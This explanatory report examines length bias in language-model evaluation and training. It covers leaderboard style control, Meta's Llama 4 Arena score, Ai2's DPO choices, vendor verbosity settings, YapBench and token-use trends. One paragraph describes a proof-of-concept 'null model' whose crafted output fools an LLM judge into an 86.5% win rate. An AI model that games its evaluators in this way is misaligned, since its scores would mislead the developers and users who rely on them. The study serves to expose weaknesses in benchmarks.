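### Did the adjustment change the incentives?

In theory, controlling for length gives developers who care about the score much less reason to pad answers, but it doesn't give them a reason to write shorter ones. In Dubois and colleagues' test, asking for concise answers lowered the controlled win rate of all six models, while asking for detail raised it for five of them. Most of the gains were small. SimPO, the training method discussed earlier, had the highest length-controlled scores in its creators' experiments, even on models where it produced longer answers than ordinary DPO.

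Controlling for length also leaves other ways to raise a score. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction. When the text was just a statement that the answer was excellent, the win rate stayed below 1%. But a text crafted to confuse the judge had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time.

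Length control inflated the null model's win rate by almost ten points, from a raw 76.9%, which the researchers attribute to the model's short output. It raised the win rate of a less refined version of the output from 59.5% to 76.8%. The regression treated the output's brevity as a disadvantage and estimated how well it would have done at full length, although it answered none of the instructions. Most of the score came from fooling the judge, which length control does not try to prevent. The experiment was a proof of concept and is not evidence that any developer has cheated this way.

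In April 2025, eight months after LMSYS introduced style control on Chatbot Arena, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model. That score put the chat version second in the main ranking, but the version people could download was a different one.

With style control switched on, the chat version fell to fifth. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, and The Decoder reports that the chat version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to optimise for human preference. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

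Meta had partly disclosed the difference in a label that, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, described the tested model as optimised for conversation. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed early technical problems for the uneven quality users had noticed and denied that the company had trained on test sets. Lambert was unconvinced, and in Interconnects' *Llama 4* he called the advertised results fake and criticised Meta for not releasing the model that had produced them.

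The episode is good evidence that optional style control had not removed the incentive to write for voters. Most people still saw the uncontrolled ranking, and Meta quoted a score from it. But the ranks suggest that length and formatting explain only part of what voters liked. Style control moved the chat version down three places, while the released version was 30 places below it. Ranks exaggerate such gaps, because neighbouring models often had almost equal scores, but the chat version must have appealed to voters in other ways.

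Tone may have been one of them. When LMArena added emoji and tone to its formula later that month, the chat version of Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 both lost places, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, gained some. Voters favoured very positive answers, but this effect (a coefficient of 0.029) was much smaller than that of length. Emoji had almost no effect. Users continued to like the chat version, which ranked ninth under the plain formula in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* on votes from April to July 2025.

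Another advantage comes from testing many models and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on the Arena in a single month before the release of Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, and no adjustment for length would correct it.

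Singh and colleagues also found that access to Arena data can help a developer train for the Arena. When they raised the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of their claims, including their figure for the share of open models.

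Arena has since tightened its rules, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A developer that wants a listed score before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the score. A model that was tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label after its release until it has collected enough new votes. Developers can still test several private versions and choose which one to release. The rules would therefore stop a company from advertising a wordy model's score and releasing a different model, but the company could still release the wordy one.

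## What have developers done about length in the models they release?

Developers document three ways of dealing with length: changing how they train a model, letting programmers or users choose a length, and giving the finished model a standing instruction to be brief. Only a change in training can remove length bias from the model itself. The clearest accounts of such changes come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab that publishes its training methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have published length settings and instructions, but their guides for programmers don't explain what they do about length during training. In 2026, each company still described one of its leading models as writing detailed or unusually long answers by default.

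### Changes to training

As early as 2023, *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ai2's report on its Tülu 2 models, listed output length next to the benchmark scores to show readers that DPO had lengthened the answers. The DPO versions also scored much higher on AlpacaEval, which did not yet correct for length, and Ai2 released them.

For the next generation, Ai2 switched to length-normalised DPO, which averages the implicit reward over an answer's tokens. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that this should help with the length bias common in human and AI preferences. But Ai2 chose the method for its benchmark scores, after training an early version of the model on the same public preference data with several methods and comparing the average scores.

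| Method | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO was the only method that beat the starting model, but it also had more runs in which to do so. Ordinary DPO had a single run, with three passes through the data. With three passes and the same learning rate, length-normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 55.7, at most half a point above ordinary DPO. Its best score came from a run with one pass, which has no matching run of ordinary DPO.

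The comparison lists no answer lengths, so it doesn't show whether the switch made Tülu 3 less wordy. Most of the twelve benchmarks in Ai2's development set test knowledge, reasoning, maths or code, and only one is length-controlled AlpacaEval. A training loss could therefore get the highest average score without shortening ordinary chat answers.

Ai2 didn't ask for brevity when it labelled the preference pairs either. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 used the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the lower-rated answers. Unneeded text would therefore count against an answer only if it led GPT-4o to lower one of those four ratings.

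Ai2 tested five AI judges for this job. The resulting models had average benchmark scores between 56.6 and 57.3, and Ai2 chose GPT-4o for its ease of use, price and speed. Because the test compared only benchmark scores, it could not show which judge would lead to the least padding.

For HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia, raters scored verbosity separately from qualities such as helpfulness, so a developer could use it to deduct points for wordiness. Ai2 tried HelpSteer2 as a source of ordinary preference pairs for the smaller Tülu 3 model and got lower benchmark scores than with its own data.

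Tülu 3's final training stage used no preference scores. The model answered maths problems and requests with checkable constraints, such as a required format. It received 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. The researchers found that adding a reward model's score made results noisier, so they left it out. A padded answer therefore earned no more than a short one, and an answer that ran past the token limit without finishing lost 10 points. Ai2 tracked response length during this stage, but only on the training tasks. These tasks give the model little practice in answering everyday questions, so padding learned in earlier stages could persist.

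Developers have since used length-normalised DPO on other models. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) retrained a model from Ai2's OLMo 2 family on that model's official preference data, and describes length normalisation as part of the OLMo setting. The value of β is 5, as in Tülu 3 and Limite 1B.

Ai2's report on its next model family, *Olmo 3* (2025), has the best evidence that a developer shortened a model's answers through training. The researchers found a length bias in their unfiltered preference data. When they controlled for length during DPO, the Instruct model's average output became substantially shorter. The answers themselves became shorter, because the model was already answering without reasoning text before DPO.

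Length control lowered the model's benchmark scores after DPO. Ai2 accepted the loss for the sake of conciseness and usability, and after the later reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model was the better one. If the researchers had chosen the model with the highest scores after DPO, they would have kept the wordier one and ended up with a weaker model. The temporary drop in scores could mean that some of the missing text was useful, or that some of the benchmarks reward length.

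Some developers release reward models rather than chatbots. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) emphasises the quality of its preference data over the strength of the underlying language model. The tests described earlier showed that careful data selection did not make these reward models neutral about length.

### OpenAI's verbosity setting

OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting with GPT-5 in August 2025. Programmers set it through the company's API, the interface their software uses to send requests to the model, so they choose the level rather than the people who read the answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the levels are low, medium and high, and medium is the default. Explicit instructions override the setting, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at every level, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter.

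The announcement includes one question, "Why is the sky blue?", answered at each level.

| Level | Approximate words | Topics covered besides why the sky is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87 | Why it isn't violet; why sunsets are red |
| Medium | 95 | Why it isn't violet; why sunsets are red |
| High | 260 | The same two, plus haze, polarised light, the skies of other planets, and the view without an atmosphere |

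The low answer explains the blue colour in its first 43 words, about half its length. The rest covers violet light and sunsets, which the question didn't mention. The violet part is easy to defend, since some readers would wonder why the sky isn't violet, but the sunset is an extra. This is only one example, and OpenAI probably picked it to illustrate the range. Still, the answer at the lowest level is longer than the question requires, and only eight words shorter than the default.

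The setting is a general guide to how much detail to give, and an OpenAI help page explains that the setting does not impose a hard limit. Programmers can also cap the number of tokens, but a cap only cuts an answer off at the limit and doesn't make the model write more concisely. In its December 2025 guide to GPT-5.2, OpenAI (2025) therefore recommends writing clear length limits into the prompt. Its sample instruction sets a default of three to six sentences or at most five bullet points.

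OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how the setting works inside the model. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one user complained that the low level had no effect. According to a post in the thread, the setting reaches the model as a line of text asking for a verbosity of 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 5 (high) on a ten-point scale. OpenAI has not confirmed this in the thread's visible posts. If the claim is right, the setting is another instruction, and it doesn't change how the model behaves without that line.

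Verbosity is separate from reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning text the model writes before it answers. Efficiency figures often count reasoning and answer text together. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens than its predecessor o3 on a set of programming tasks, with both at high reasoning effort. That total can fall because the model reasons less or writes less code, so the drop doesn't show that users got shorter explanations.

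OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-6* that GPT-6 Astra did better on several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens, but also warns that the model "tends toward detailed, formatted responses", with lists and tables that make text easy to scan. For applications that need plainer prose, OpenAI provides prompts asking for short paragraphs, fewer lists and no closing summaries. These prompts mostly concern style, and one could make answers longer by asking the model to develop its points with enough support to be useful.

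### Anthropic's instructions to be brief

Anthropic tells programmers in *Prompting Claude Opus 5* that the model's default responses are longer than those of earlier Opus models. The files it writes, such as reports and summaries, are often longer too, and it comments more while carrying out multi-step tasks. Lowering the effort setting can reduce its reasoning text but doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer.

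Anthropic's remedy is a written instruction. The sample it provides calls for focused, brief responses with short caveats, and for a high-level summary when someone wants an explanation, unless they request depth. Anthropic also suggests adding a one-line reminder near the end of long prompts and, for documents, telling the model not to add filler sections or redundant summaries. It describes a short instruction of this kind as effective but gives no measurements.

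Anthropic uses nearly the same wording in the model's system prompt in its own app. A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In the version dated 9 November, included in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise to avoid overwhelming the person".

This rule is broader than the company's earlier one. In a 2025 edition of *System prompts*, Anthropic gave instructions to answer very simple questions concisely but to be thorough elsewhere. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the published prompts for another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, and found that the company had added the general rule in version 5.1, after leaving it out of version 5.

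Other parts of the Opus 5 prompt call for more text. If someone wants a persuasive case for a political position, Claude should finish with opposing views or disputed evidence. If someone demands a one-word verdict on a contested issue, Claude may decline and give a fuller answer. The extra length in these cases comes from a decision Anthropic made openly, so it shouldn't be attributed to a biased reward.

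According to the current edition of Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the app's instructions do not apply to the API, so a programmer who sends Opus 5 a request without any instruction about length gets the longer default. Anthropic also publishes only one version of the app's instructions, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions used in other chats, so outsiders can't check whether every user gets the same rule about length.

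Instructions about style can have side effects. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) criticizes Fable 5 and Opus 5 for writing "short, curt points compressed into dense paragraphs", and attributes this partly to an earlier system prompt that discouraged bullet points. On this account, the models stopped using bullets but still wrote as though they were making lists. This is one commentator's impression, but it shows how a model can follow a rule about form without becoming easier to read. An instruction to be brief could produce clipped, dense answers in the same way.

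Long answers can also affect safety. In its assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's responses were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about harm reduction, which means helping people lower the risks of something dangerous they may do anyway. The extra detail in those conversations could itself be a risk, and a general measure of wordiness would not detect this problem.

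Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes the latest Claude models as less verbose than their predecessors, with Opus 5 as the exception. But its example is that a model may skip the summary after using a tool, which is little evidence of how it answers everyday questions. The page also covers Opus 5.5, but its list of differences from Opus 5 doesn't mention response length, so it is unclear whether Anthropic changed the default length of answers in Opus 5.5.

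### A matter of taste, or a default nobody fixed?

There is a good case for letting users choose how long a model's answers are. A physics student may want all 260 words about the sky, while someone listening to a voice assistant may want 40. No single default suits both, so a verbosity setting would be useful even in a model with no length bias. On this view, OpenAI did not admit failure by offering three levels.

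The less generous reading is that developers added a length control because their training still produced answers that were too long. The control changes the amount of text but doesn't separate useful detail from padding. It also helps only when someone uses it, and people who read answers in another company's product usually can't. They get the default setting, medium, unless the product's programmer changes it.

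For Opus 5, the second reading fits better. Anthropic says its prompting advice covers the behaviours that most often need tuning, and it lists response length first. In its own app, it asks the model to be brief from the start instead of leaving the choice to each user. Neither step would make much sense if the longer default suited most people. Anthropic may have decided that programmers doing complex work need fuller answers, but it would then have had less reason to warn them about length.

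The instruction alone would be weaker evidence. Fable 5.1 received the same sentence, although Anthropic counts it among models that are less verbose than their predecessors. A company may write such a rule to set a house style, or because editing a prompt is much cheaper and faster than retraining a model.

The evidence on OpenAI is more evenly balanced. Its description of GPT-6 Astra suggests that the default is still too detailed for some applications, but the company presents this as a style to adjust rather than a fault. None of the GPT-5 announcement, the GPT-6 guide and Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 gives an average answer length or describes a length correction in training. Both companies may well train with length-corrected rewards without mentioning it.

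Usage figures would help decide between the two readings, but OpenAI included none in either document. If programmers who changed OpenAI's setting chose low far more often than high, medium would probably be too long for most purposes. An even split would support the idea that length is a matter of taste.

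## Are released models less wordy than they were?

Newer models as a group are not less wordy than older ones, though some have improved a lot. On requests that need only a few words, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 adds about a third as much unneeded text as GPT-4 Turbo did. Other developers' models have not changed in a consistent direction. On exam questions, answers grew several times longer between 2023 and 2025, but much of the extra text consists of steps that help a model reach the right answer. Few tests cover the apps most people use, where a model's answers can be much longer or shorter than through the API.

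### Extra text on simple requests

Borisov and colleagues built a benchmark, YapBench, around their idea of a minimal sufficient answer. It contains 304 English prompts that need only a short reply: 60 vague or empty messages, such as "help" or a row of dots, 126 factual questions, and 118 requests for one line of code. The researchers wrote the shortest adequate answer to each prompt and then measured

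excess = characters in the model's answer − characters in the shortest adequate answer,

counting any negative result as zero. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the shortest answer is "0". A 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about pressure and impurities has an excess of 146.

A model's overall score is the average of its median excesses on the three kinds of prompt. Medians keep a few very long replies from dominating the score. The count leaves out reasoning text and formatting marks.

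Of the 76 models in the published results, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest overall excess, at 22.7 characters, or about four words. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 had the highest, at 1,427 characters, or well over 200 words. The table shows the median excess for OpenAI's main models, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Vague messages | Factual questions | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
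| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.5 | 63 | 616 | 252.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 328 | 168.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

The overall excess rose elevenfold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, then fell by about two thirds. Nearly all the fall came from the coding requests. GPT-4 Turbo typically added about 100 words of explanation around a one-line command, while GPT-5.2 adds three or four. GPT-5 was also the least wordy of all 76 models on factual questions.

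The result was the opposite for OpenAI's models on vague messages. One prompt was just the number 42. GPT-5.2 recognised it as the "Answer to the Ultimate Question" from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and invited the user to explain if they meant something else. This seems reasonable, but it is longer than the benchmark's ideal reply, a brief request for clarification. Gemini 3 Flash also covered the atomic number of molybdenum, the angle of rainbows, a baseball player's shirt number and the character code for an asterisk.

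GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks first, but it leads GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, by only about ten words per answer. The results show that a capable model can be brief, and that a developer can remove a lot of unneeded text from one kind of answer without removing it from another. They don't show how OpenAI did this. It may have corrected for length in training or trained its models on more examples of terse code.

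Among other developers, some newer models improved and others got worse. The excess fell from 540 characters with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 226 with Gemini 3 Pro, and from 1,427 with Z.AI's GLM-4.5 to 66 with GLM-4.7. But it rose from 200 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 285 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and slightly, from 313 to 343, between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Over three versions of Google's smaller Flash models, it fell from 327 to 211, then rose to 339.

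Models of the same generation can also differ. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excess of 97 characters, about a third of Sonnet 4.5's. When asked only for the Git command that shows a project's status, Sonnet 4.5 gave the command but also explained what it displays, wrote out sample output and listed some variations. A beginner might appreciate the extra detail.

Across the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones had slightly more excess text. The correlation was 0.21, so release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. With no real trend, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up by chance in more than one in ten samples of this size. There is therefore no sign of a general decline in wordiness, though the evidence is too weak to establish an increase.

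An earlier comparison also found the shortest answers among older models. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) compared the length of models' answers with that of the reference answers in several question-answering datasets. Models from the GPT-3 family mostly wrote one to three times as much as the reference. The GPT-4 and Llama 2 families mostly wrote three to ten times as much, and the Llama 3.1 family often wrote more than ten times as much. Some of the reference answers averaged under ten tokens, so a reader might have wanted a little more, but that doesn't explain why the gap was so much wider for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 2.

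YapBench cannot detect overcorrection, because every prompt has a short ideal answer. A model that answered every request in one word would score very well, even if that made it useless for explaining how to rewire a lamp. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that need detail, to avoid rewarding excessive brevity. They don't check whether answers are correct, reasoning that nearly any chat model can handle such easy questions.

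The published results end with models from December 2025, so they don't include newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

### Longer answers to harder questions

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has recorded how many tokens models write on standard tests. One of these is GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the average tokens per question and the accuracy of several models that do not write separate reasoning text.

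| Model | Released | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 216 | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 565 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 589 | 49% |
| GPT-4o, updated | November 2024 | 726 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 797 | 67% |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 200 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 432 | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 354 | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 591 | 66% |

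GPT-4.1 wrote 3.7 times as much as GPT-4 and got more than twice as many questions right. The final answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so most of the remaining text is probably working. Writing out the steps makes a hard problem easier to solve, and a model without separate reasoning text has to write them in the visible answer. Much of the added length may therefore be useful rather than verbose.

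Some of it does look like padding, though. The November 2024 update of GPT-4o wrote 23% more than the August version on GPQA, 13% more on a set of hard maths problems and 19% more on a mock maths competition, but its accuracy was the same or slightly lower on all three. On GPQA, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 18% less than Claude 3 Opus and raised accuracy from 47% to 55%. Llama 3.1-8B wrote 1,043 tokens per question and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 109, but both scored about what random guessing would.

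Epoch AI reported in a newsletter that responses to benchmark questions were getting longer over time. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), citing Epoch's analysis, says average length was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year for ordinary models and 5 a year for reasoning models. Length roughly doubled each year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which fits the figure for ordinary models fairly well.

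Epoch's table stops in April 2025, and models since then appear to need fewer tokens for the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post that discusses later Epoch data, compares two models that both scored about 27% on a set of advanced maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens at high reasoning effort, and in December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million at low effort. The two models have the same score but different effort settings, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models write less by default, and a developer can use the saved tokens on harder problems instead.

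Long answers to professional questions are a better test of padding than exams because people have to read them. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) gave AI agents legal research questions and compared their answers with expert answers that averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words, more than four times as many, and only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the experts. The extra text was mostly headings, explanations of undisputed legal points, and background the question did not call for. The expert answers went straight to the holding and the main authorities.

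Models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher (rank correlation of about 0.7). But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score, and its answers averaged only about 990 words, among the shortest. The researchers therefore suspect that more capable models happen to write more, and that length itself doesn't raise scores. A lawyer might still want some of the background, since an answer that shows each step is easier to check.

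### Reasoning text grew for a different reason

Reasoning models write far more than ordinary ones, but users don't have to read most of it. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without reasoning text, averaged 591 tokens per GPQA question without it and 13,013 with a large reasoning allowance, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 77%.

These counts combine the reasoning and the answer. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* explains that most recent closed models don't share their raw reasoning, so outsiders count the tokens the developer bills for, which include both. Fivefold annual growth in that total shows almost nothing about whether the answer has become longer.

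The growth comes largely from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as in Tülu 3's final training stage. If a model's attempts with more working are correct more often, this training makes long working more likely, even if nobody prefers long answers.

The extra working does help. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes part of these models' advantage to their longer reasoning. Using Epoch's data, the philosopher Toby Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's maths scores against the number of tokens it wrote. The scores rise in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic token axis, so each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of points. Going from 10,000 tokens to 20,000 gains about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as many extra tokens.

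Part of the growth may also come from a quirk in a popular training algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed, compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question. In simplified form, the push it gives to each token is

(1 / length of the attempt) × (reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards.

A positive push makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, and the two correct ones earn 1 point each. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the second part of the formula is about +1.73 for a correct attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. The formula also divides this value by the attempt's length.

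| Attempt | Push on each token if correct | Push on each token if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | +0.0035 | −0.0012 |
| 5,000 tokens | +0.00035 | −0.00012 |

Training reinforces short correct attempts more strongly than long ones, but it penalizes long wrong attempts less than short ones, which favors longer wrong answers. This second effect can dominate on hard problems, where most attempts are wrong.

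Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this problem in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by length or by the spread of the rewards. In their experiments, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up. GRPO's division by length favors long wrong answers, even though SimPO, the preference-training loss described earlier, uses the same division to stop long answers from gaining an advantage.

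Better labels or a length-corrected reward model would not change the value of longer reasoning or the quirk in GRPO, because neither depends on raters. A program checks the answers, and it doesn't score their length. Unneeded reasoning text wastes time, money and electricity, while padding in the answer also wastes the reader's attention.

Reasoning text has not grown uniformly. On Epoch's hard maths problems, OpenAI's o3 averaged 3,219 tokens, compared with 4,133 for o1, and was slightly more accurate. On GPQA, however, o3 wrote about 20% more than o1.

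Habits from reasoning can still appear in visible answers. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral reports that adding examples of long reasoning to the training data of its ordinary chat models raised their scores on science and maths tests. The models also began to produce internal monologues, reflect excessively and backtrack, which Mistral considered unnatural in a chat model. Mistral suspects that its models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 differ in verbosity because Alibaba included a stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning that Mistral left out.

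On YapBench, turning reasoning on usually made little difference to how wordy the answers were. For 10 of the 14 models that Borisov and colleagues tested both ways, the overall excess changed by less than 10%. Among the other four, DeepSeek-v3.2's excess halved, from 426 characters to 215, and the excess for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus tripled, from 267 to 800.

### Answers in the apps

YapBench measures answers through the API, with no system prompt. Most people use an app, with the developer's system prompt and perhaps different settings. Anthropic's instruction to be brief, for example, would have had no effect on these results.

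Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent the same 100 prompts to the APIs and web apps of Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, ran a similar test in April 2026 with 50 health questions that patients had posted online, asking each three times. The table gives the average answer lengths.

| Model | Questions | API | App |
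|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sensitive topics | 2,333 characters | 1,746 characters |
| GPT-5 | Sensitive topics | 1,389 characters | 2,752 characters |
| GPT-5.3 | Health | 268 words | 377 words |
| GPT-5.4 | Health | 425 words | 451 words |

Gemini was much wordier than GPT-5 through the API, but GPT-5 was wordier in the apps. Lipphardt and colleagues studied content moderation, using prompts on subjects such as religion, hate speech and crime. They did not include harmless questions for comparison, so warnings and refusals could account for some of the differences in length. The results are a reason to distrust rankings from the API, but they don't show that ChatGPT doubles the length of ordinary answers.

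The health questions are closer to everyday use. GPT-5.3's answers were 41% longer in ChatGPT than through the API, but they mentioned only 14% more clinical concepts, such as diagnoses and tests. The ChatGPT answers contained more headings and lists, and 98% of them asked the user for more information or offered to continue, compared with 71% through the API. They were also about one school grade easier to read. Some of the extra text may have made the advice clearer, while some mainly kept the conversation going.

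GPT-5.4's answers differed much less in length, and the app's answers mentioned slightly fewer clinical concepts. Pu and colleagues counted a short introduction that ChatGPT displayed before the answer, which may account for part of the 26-word difference. Unlike GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 used reasoning and web search, so its longer answers don't show that the newer model is wordier.

Researchers can't easily fix this by copying an app's settings. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks and found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs than in the apps. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts and adjusting other settings changed some results but did not reliably close the gap. The study measured accuracy and consistency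 rather than length, but length would probably be just as hard to reproduce.

Voice apps show how much the length of a model's answers depends on product choices. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared written and spoken answers from four assistants, with 30 answers in each setting. Typical text answers were 2.9 times as long as voice answers for Claude and 9.2 times as long for Gemini and Grok. ChatGPT's were about the same length in both, at 118 and 113 words. Developers can evidently get much shorter answers when long ones would be tiresome to hear. This doesn't mean the written answers are too long, because people can skim text but not speech.

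These studies show that the API is a poor guide to what app users receive. But none of them follows an app over several years, so they can't show whether answers in the apps have become shorter.

### Records of real use

Logs of real requests avoid the artificial prompts of a benchmark, but the available ones show opposite trends in output length. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, and found that output tokens per request almost tripled, mostly because of reasoning text. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) used logs from another source and found that the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100.

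Both findings can be accurate. A few very long responses raise an average but hardly affect a median, and the spread of lengths in the second set of logs widened towards the end of the year. The services may also have different users, and the most popular models in the second set changed during the year.

The mix of requests also affects the median output length. In the second set of logs, the median input was thousands of tokens long, far longer than a typical question typed into a chat box. Many of these requests probably came from software that sends a model a large document or body of code and needs only a brief result. On OpenRouter, programming requests were three to four times as long as general ones. If programs that need short outputs make up more of the traffic, the median output length falls even when every model answers each question at the same length as before.

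The decline in the second set was also smaller when the researchers grouped users by when they joined and looked at each user's typical output. A few heavy users sending many requests with short outputs could explain part of the overall decline.

The token counts in these logs reflect changes in both what people ask and how models answer. To measure a change in wordiness, researchers would need to compare similar requests from different years, count reasoning text separately and judge how much each answer needed to include.
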